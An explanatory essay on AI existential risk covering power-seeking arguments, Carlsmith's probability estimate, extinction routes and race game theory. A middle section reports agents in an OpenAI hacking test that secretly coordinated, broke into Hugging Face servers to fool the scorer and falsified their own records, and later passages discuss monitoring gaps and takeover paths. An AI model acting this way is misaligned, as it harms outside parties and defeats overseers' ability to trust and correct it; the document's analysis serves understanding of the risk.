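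Neither safeguard works well against a system that knows its developers are testing it. If such a system wanted to act on its own goal later, it would have a reason to behave well until they released it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but points out that it requires several conditions at once. The system must care about what happens after the test, gain enough from its release to make the pretence worthwhile, and fool people who are watching for such pretence. He is unsure how often these conditions would all be met.

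### Why most goals favour keeping power

A system with a strange goal might do little harm if it pursued that goal only in ways people approved of. The worry is that it might seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Bostrom lists five things that would be useful to a wide range of intelligent systems: continuing to exist, keeping their present goals, becoming smarter, improving their technology and acquiring resources. This theory is called instrumental convergence, and it underlies Russell's coffee robot example.

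Alex Turner, who gave the one in three estimate in New Delhi, proved with colleagues that in a broad class of mathematical models, most possible goals make it best to keep options open. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best for its goal, staying on will be the better choice nine times out of ten.

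LeCun thinks this way of talking about AI confuses intelligence with instincts. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that an AI would lack them unless somebody built them in. When Russell brought up the coffee robot in an online debate that year, LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He thought engineers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

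LeCun is right that a limited goal gives an AI only a limited reason to resist shutdown. But Russell's argument doesn't assume that the robot has a survival instinct, so pointing out that AI lacks one doesn't answer it. Many of the jobs companies want AI to do are also open-ended. Someone who asks an AI to run a business, for example, wants it to keep making money, with no limit on how much is enough. LeCun's safeguards also assume that engineers can give the machine the goal they want, which current training doesn't guarantee.

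A better objection to Turner's theorem is that training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers reward systems for accepting correction, so the goals that training produces may be among the few that don't favour seeking power. Proponents can reply that training also rewards a system for pretending convincingly to accept correction. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers can distinguish real acceptance from pretence.

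In 2023, Hadshar found the theoretical case for power-seeking fairly strong but the evidence from real systems weak. Some agents had sought power in very simple simulated environments. Language models had produced statements of willingness to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, but they could have been imitating their training data. She found no convincing real-world example of an AI system seeking power. She also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and most of them considered the evidence at least somewhat speculative or uncertain. Several said experiments were only a small part of why they were concerned. Hadshar concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

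### Whether a more capable system would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. They also think humanity would get only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because failure would leave nobody in a position to try again. Developers can test their methods on an AI that is too weak to take over, but they can't be sure the same methods will work on one that is strong enough.

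Unlike a chess player, who starts with the same pieces as the opponent, a superintelligence would start with whatever access people had given it. The distinction between capability, how well a system performs tasks, and power, its ability to change the world around it, is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they would want to see an AI work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with anything important. Its owners can also limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could ever be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

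Carlsmith agrees that a clever system wouldn't automatically become powerful, but he describes several ways it could gain power. It could pay people to work for it, persuade them or blackmail them. It could also influence politics, develop new technology and coordinate with copies of itself. Much of this could be peaceful, since an AI that provides valuable services would acquire money and influence legitimately. He compares the danger with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

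Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards depend on people continuing to use them. A business that falls behind its rivals will be tempted to give its AI broader permissions and check its work less often. Reliable performance on minor tasks would be poor evidence of safety if the system was behaving well only until it had more power. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system might have reason to keep up this good behavior long after its release.

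An AI that could outsmart people would still have to take many steps to control them permanently, and people could notice at any of them. Carlsmith expects early failures to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Accidents have led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and most of the world avoids human cloning. This is the best reason to think that people could recover from serious mistakes with AI, but it is less convincing if AI research speeds up tenfold, because people would have much less time to react to each failure before a more capable system arrived.

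### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided his version of the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. In 2021 he gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some important tasks, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how power would help them.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
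|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
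| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%. None of the six premises is about extinction, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors.

The total changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. If the third premise had a probability of 80% instead of 40%, the total would double to about 10%. If it had a probability of 10%, the total would fall to about 1.3%. Small changes to all the probabilities can have a large combined effect. Someone who gave each premise 80% would get a total of 26%, and someone who gave each 90% would get 53%, though the two would probably describe their views in similar words.

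In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the paper's premises, but certainty about the first two would alone raise the total to 9.9%. The second premise, at least, looks more likely than it did in 2021, because companies already compete to sell AI agents that plan and act for their users.

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on his exact figure of 5%. Using low and high estimates for each premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the total too low, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three premises and still got about 5%, but this was a weak test because he was already used to his first answer. He also notes that a power-seeking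 AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false, so 5% is a minimum if his figures for the premises are right.

The third, fourth and fifth premises are about losing control, and their combined probability is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 10.4%. So in 2021 Carlsmith thought that if people could build such systems and had strong reasons to, there was about a one in ten chance that they would permanently lose control of them by 2070. Yudkowsky and Soares think that losing control of a superintelligence is nearly certain. To reach even 95% using Carlsmith's premises, they would need to give these three an average probability of more than 98%.

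Part of this difference comes from the systems they have in mind. Carlsmith includes AI that outperforms the best people in only some fields, which people might well be able to contain. Yudkowsky and Soares mean AI that is better at nearly everything, so they can reasonably give the fifth premise a much higher probability. Their disagreement over the third premise is harder to explain this way. Carlsmith thinks developers may find it fairly easy to train out dangerous power-seeking before they can build such systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares see almost no chance of that with current methods. Choosing between a cautious estimate and near certainty requires judging how well training will work on systems that nobody has built.

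### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The best evidence from real systems comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into software through one particular flaw and prove it by retrieving hidden data. The agents weren't supposed to contact one another. The makers of the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

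METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents discovered an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its servers.

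METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They didn't need to steal the answers, because they had already worked out how to produce them. But they believed that the scorer would also check how each agent had got its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they tended to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some situations, which may explain this, but METR didn't investigate the training. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the records it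 examined, all in small tests. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people.

These findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on the questions with METR. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said the text marks any removal important to its conclusions. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that these agents had lied in their analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

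Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security, and they might eventually control the development of its AI. A commenter on her post suggested a milder reading, in which the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and communicated and hid information because it helped them do so.

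The milder reading is probably right about these agents, but it isn't very reassuring. Instrumental convergence predicts that a system with an ordinary goal will gain access and hide what it is doing when that helps. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and that was enough to lead hundreds of them to attack another company. The attack was also a clear case of specification gaming, since OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could hack without cheating, and they pursued the score instead. Hadshar could find no convincing real-world example of power-seeking in 2023, and this attack comes close. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's assurance that an AI will have only the power that people give it.

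The incident is much weaker evidence for a takeover. METR found no sign that the agents sought lasting power. They sought access for as long as it might help with the test, and their activity fell sharply once many of their runs ended. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. People were slow to stop the agents but were able to do so, so this wasn't a full loss of control.

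### Why the present risk is low

A month later, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its own models, covering February to July 2026. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR examined that conclusion in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training.

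METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version already contained some awkward admissions, and the contents list of Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

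METR's review gives critics good grounds for saying that current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't help them argue that superintelligence would be safe. Whether the low rating will hold for future models depends on the reason for it. If today's models are safe because they can't yet do enough damage, that protection will weaken as they improve. There would be some reason to expect more capable models to be safe too if developers had learned how to give today's models the right goals, because the same methods might still work.

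METR couldn't rule out misalignment, but it didn't find models with dangerous long-term goals either. Developers may also learn from failures like the one in July. They can fix impossible tests, isolate agents properly and stop rewarding the behaviour that led to the attack. Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether those repairs would hold for a system much more capable than its developers, and no experiment on a weaker system can settle the question.

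Future evidence may be harder to interpret. Cotra points out that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, though they could easily have done more, and she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear. A year without incidents could mean training had improved, or that agents had become better at avoiding detection. To tell which, companies would need monitoring that can catch a capable system trying to hide. They could test their monitoring now by getting some models to conceal what they are doing and checking how often the monitors notice. However, a superintelligence might find a method that none of those models had tried.

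## Whether loss of control would lead to extinction

The campaign group ControlAI warns in *What is AI Extinction Risk?* that superintelligent AI "could overpower and wipe out humanity". But some researchers who expect AI to overpower humanity doubt that it would wipe humanity out. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, but the abstract gives extinction only as an example. Ryan Greenblatt goes further in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. He finds it implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and puts the chance at about 25%.

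Proponents describe three ways loss of control could lead to extinction. AI could make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal, kill people because they are a threat, or gradually take over the work that gives people an income and a say in how their countries are run.

### Death as a side effect

Nate Soares makes the case for the first route in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes an AI that doesn't care about people at all and could reach its goals more easily with more energy and materials. Living things contain energy it could use, and the sun provides far more. If the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, and everyone would die without the AI attacking anybody. Some people hope that it would mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone, but Soares points out that it could mine both.

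Christiano replied in the comments that he thinks a more ordinary disaster is likelier, in which industry grows as fast as it can and ruins the climate long before anyone encloses the sun. But he thinks an AI could avoid this at very little loss to itself. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, while Greenblatt guesses less than a month. Both think this would use up a billionth or less of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Christiano says that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, so an AI that cared even slightly about people might spare them.

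Yudkowsky answers this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The AI would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight by leaving a gap in its collectors for the Earth. He compares this to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is the same fraction, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky is right that losing so little sunlight isn't in itself a reason for the AI to spare the Earth. But Arnault presumably spends more than $77 on plenty of things he cares about only slightly, and Christiano claims that an AI might care about people to that small degree.

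Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks training produces messy preferences, which could easily include some slight concern for the civilisation that built the AI. Soares concedes it is moderately likely that an AI would care about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals. This resembles his and Yudkowsky's example of sucralose, which people invented because they liked sugar.

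Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on this question. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that slight motivation would be enough. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that people would survive for this reason. One commenter found the reasoning sensible but put the first number at no more than 10% to 15%, which lowers the result to at most 12%. Most of the commenter's remaining hope was that the AI would keep some humans to trade with aliens. Nobody has data that could decide between 85% and 15%, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort".

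An AI's slight concern for people could also fail to save them if several AI systems were competing. An AI that slowed down to protect the climate might lose to one that didn't, even if both would have preferred people to live. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

### Killing to win or keep power

Soares also argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill people deliberately, because even if they couldn't threaten it themselves, they could build another superintelligence that might. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using much more energy than the person does.

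An AI that has already won by a wide margin could realistically guard people instead of killing them. A weaker one might not be able to make people harmless without killing them, or might threaten mass killing to make them back down and then carry out the threat. Greenblatt adds that failed takeovers could also kill many people, although an AI might spare people because it needed human allies. If he and Christiano are right, slower progress in AI would give people more time to prevent a takeover, but any attempt during that time would come from weaker systems and could kill more people.

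Greenblatt's rough estimates, all assuming that misaligned AI has taken over, are as follows.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Killing to take or keep power | 5% |
| AI that actively wants people dead | 4% |
| All causes | About 25% |

He also expects about half of all living people to die on average, combining a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance that about 35% do. Someone who accepted these figures and gave a takeover a 20% chance would put the chance of extinction at 5% and expect a tenth of the world's population to die on average.

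### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the American think tank RAND, examines whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since it would leave survivors.

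The team examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. It worked out how much destruction it would take to leave no survivors, and compared this with what each method could do. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls these simulations, but Vermeer's account sounds more like a set of calculations.

Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they would be too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, AI would also have to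 reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team couldn't say whether this was likely but couldn't rule it out.

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

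In all three scenarios, the team concluded that AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any of the four capabilities would fail. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be "very hard" but not impossible. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, also concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

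The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND's test for extinction risk was too strict, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. The group argued that an AI that took control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. One commenter thought this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone.

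The commenter is right about what RAND studied, but the Observatory is right that control makes killing easier. After a takeover, nobody would be left to restrict dangerous chemicals or protect isolated communities. As the Dutch example shows, conquest usually leaves most people alive because occupiers want workers and taxpayers. An AI with its own workforce wouldn't have that reason to keep people alive.

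RAND's requirement that AI must aim at extinction holds for the three scenarios, which would all take deliberate and persistent effort, but not for the side effects that worry Soares and Christiano. In those cases, an AI transforms the planet for its own purposes and people die because nothing stops it. RAND tested what an AI could do to a world that people still run, so its findings apply much less to a world that AI already runs.

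The best protection on RAND's list, at least for now, is that AI needs people to maintain its infrastructure. If a pandemic killed enough people, the power stations and data centres would almost certainly shut down, and the AI with them, so a sensible AI would keep people alive for as long as it needed them. Proponents reply that it could wait until robots were able to do the work. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

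How long this protection lasts depends on whether AI becomes able to escape control before robots can run an economy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, which judged that current systems can't cause a loss of control. If AI gained that ability soon, it would probably have to rely on people for years, giving them some chance to notice and fight back. If AI took decades to gain it, robots might already be able to run an economy by then.

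### Losing influence without a takeover

The third route requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden jump in capabilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. People earn money by doing useful work and spend it on what they want, so businesses have a reason to provide coffee, houses and medicine. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make things for them.

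Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats everyone risks a coup. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and policed by machines could ignore its citizens more safely than any government in history. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that destroys its followers has usually died out with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

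Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people might be richer than today, through welfare payments or shares in AI companies, while AI made more and more of the decisions. In the second, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows this process in a flowchart that starts with AI displacing workers and ends with people unable to meet their basic needs. Extinction would be the extreme case, and Kulveit and colleagues say only that it is plausible.

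Economists have a standard reason to doubt that people would become worthless. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a robot can draft 100 contracts or cook ten meals in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or cook one meal. For every meal the robot cooks, it drafts ten fewer contracts. Its owner does better to keep it on contracts and pay a person to cook, as long as each meal costs less than ten contracts are worth.

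Comparative advantage shows that trade can be profitable, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. A robot's owner will buy a second robot if it costs less to run than a person costs to feed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still exist, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Trade also requires both sides to respect property. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can turn the materials they are made of into a better trading partner. The trade argument is therefore much stronger while people still make and enforce the laws than after a takeover.

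While people still make the laws, they could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. That danger is real but distant, because citizens would negotiate the arrangement while they still had votes and jobs. They could demand part ownership of AI companies, which a later government would find harder to take away than a monthly payment.

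Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario leaves out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as AI companies using their profits to lobby for weaker rules, but Jedlička finds no feedback in their account that limits it. He argues that societies notice when they are changing and fight about it. The American backlash against data centres in 2026 looks like an early example. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect any company or country that holds back to fall behind its competitors, and automated police to make protest less effective.

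Whether resistance succeeds probably depends on when it starts, because workers can strike only while somebody needs their work. But this is still the least convincing of the three routes to extinction, because billions of people would have to grow poorer over many years, see why, and still fail to stop it. It is more convincing as a route to a future in which people are prosperous but powerless, since they have less reason to resist while their lives are improving. But Jedlička expects that the conflict could itself bring sudden upheavals, perhaps before advanced AI arrives.

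### What changes if people survive

An outcome can involve many deaths without a loss of control, or the reverse, so the possible outcomes don't form a single scale from mild to severe. Barrett and colleagues list three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, lasting disempowerment, and a collapse too severe to recover from. The table adds a recoverable disaster and splits disempowerment in two.

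| Outcome | Who survives | Whether people can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | Most people, or at least enough to rebuild | Yes |
| Comfortable disempowerment | Nearly everyone | No, AI keeps control |
| Permanent collapse | Some people | No, even if no AI is in charge |
| Disempowerment of a remnant | A few, where AI allows it | No, AI keeps control |
| Extinction | Nobody | No |

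The top row would include an AI attack that killed a billion people before the survivors shut the AI down, and the second a takeover that killed no one but that nobody could ever reverse.

Greenblatt and Christiano both think that whether humans would die out or survive under AI rule should hardly affect how much effort goes into preventing a takeover. Greenblatt says that raising the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change what people do. Both men care deeply about the long future that humanity would lose in either case. Soares cares about it even more, and says this is why he hasn't thought much about whether an AI might keep a few people in some corner of the universe.

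Another commenter on Soares's post objected that most people don't share this priority and care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. To them, "everyone will die" and "people will lose control" are very different warnings, and using the first when the evidence supports only the second would mislead them. The commenter compared this to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone on Earth. Soares replied that he does expect death, and that he thinks it unlikely that people will live on with limited territory and technology.

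The objection is a good reason for proponents to choose their words carefully, but there is still a case for caution, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. If a takeover would kill half of them on average, as Greenblatt estimates, a 1% chance of one means about 40 million expected deaths. That figure is lower if a takeover is likely to be peaceful. Someone who believed that, and who didn't mind living comfortably under machines, could reasonably accept a much higher risk of takeover in return for cures and wealth. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development partly because people care so much about its benefits. After a loss of control, people would keep those benefits only if the AI went on providing them.

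Whether the concern is extinction or loss of control matters more for deciding which precautions to take. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases, all of which would make it harder to kill everyone. These measures would do little to stop an AI from taking control with few deaths, but the AI safety research he also supports might help prevent that. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, even AI systems that did what their owners asked could leave people powerless, and preventing that would require changes to taxes, ownership and government as well as better AI training.

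Permanent loss of control would be a defeat for a government that wants to dominate its rivals, even if all its citizens survived. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could place itself above all other states, but that an escaped superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch". The argument that a race could leave both countries worse off therefore doesn't depend on extinction, as long as the loss of control is permanent and racing makes it more likely.

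## How a race between two states raises the risk

Safety work takes time, and a company that spends six months testing a model gives rivals that skip the tests six months to catch up or get ahead. Proponents think a race makes losing control of AI more likely because competitors drop precautions to keep up with the least careful one.

The more the two states fear losing, the more precautions they drop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", whose followers expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They think that country could disable an opponent's weapons, even nuclear ones, while losing little itself. A government that believed this would see coming second as close to surrender. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr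 Wang that officials who see the choice as "risk omnicide or lose" might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. But the doctrine assumes that the winner can control its superintelligence.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

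A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this resembles real AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose n teams all choose the same safety level, and one of them then lowers its own by a small amount ε.

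- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/µ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and that win is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n.

A team benefits from cutting safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

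In the model, if two states have an enmity (e) of 1 and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (µ) is 1.5, each state chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five competitors, the chance would be 70%. If enmity fell to 0.5, the two states would choose complete safety. The risk also falls as skill becomes more important relative to cutting corners.

The model's least intuitive result concerns what the teams know about one another. For the same two states, it gives these chances of disaster:

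| What each state knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

A state that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. When both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the size of its lead and e is the enmity between the states. This is just low enough that the other state gains nothing by trying to overtake it. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster. Learning that a rival is close behind can therefore be very dangerous.

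Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy, finding that it makes restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each can see the other's progress and respond to it, which gives both a reason to hold back. But if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

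The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting. The United States and China have watched each other's AI for years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if AI research became so fast that a few months decided the outcome, the two countries might not have time to respond to each other. Knowing the other was close could then push both to cut corners, as Armstrong and colleagues predict.

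### When racing pays

The teams in Armstrong's model have to race, but they can choose how carefully. Suppose instead that two states can each race to superintelligence or hold back, and that human extinction has probability p if either one races. Both states value extinction at 0. The other values in this example are invented.

| What the states do | Value if humanity survives | Average value at p = 10% | Average value at p = 60% |
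|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other | 4.5 and 0.9 | 2 and 0.4 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1.8 each | 0.8 each |

If the other state holds back, racing is worth 5(1 − p) on average and holding back is worth 3, so racing is the better choice only if p is below 0.4. Below that point the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2026, people who say "if we don't build it, they will" are assuming this kind of game.

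When p is above 0.4, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because 2(1 − p) is always more than 1 − p. Mutual restraint is stable only if each state trusts the other enough, and the trust required falls as the danger rises. At p = 0.5, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, while at p = 0.8, a 10% likelihood is enough.

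Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, uses similar games to argue that AI is not an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she starts with an ordinary arms race, in which a side that spends one unit on weapons can take ten from an unarmed rival, so both sides should build. If building AI is certain to destroy everyone, neither side should build, even if the other does, because building would use up a unit and save nobody. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each side should do whatever the other does. With her payoffs, a side no longer gains by building alone once that chance reaches 45%, close to the 40% in the example above.

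Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates are racing, but if the horses are full of enemy soldiers, the fastest city gains nothing. Grace argues that even if companies are building AI as fast as they can, this doesn't prove they have good reason to.

Her argument works best for someone who already thinks the danger is high. Many researchers estimate the risk of extinction at between 5% and 20%, and a government that accepted those estimates and the values in the example would race. However, p in the game is the chance of extinction if somebody races, which could be much higher than the overall chance. The example also makes extinction only one point worse than falling behind. If extinction were worth −15 instead of 0, racing alone would stop being the better choice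 at p = 0.1. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma if they value survival and victory differently.

The two governments may also disagree about p. Suppose Washington puts it at 10% and Beijing puts it at 60%. With the example's original values, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, so Beijing's best response is to race too, even though it thinks extinction is the most likely result. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race, and convincing only the other government of the danger won't stop it.

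Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which racing can be a mistake even when the risk is low. In one example, misaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but half the benefit of that work goes to the rival, which does more good than winning without safety work would. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace says her models "probably aren't very good". But the model shows that the two-state example relies on the assumption that nothing a state does can make its rival's AI safer.

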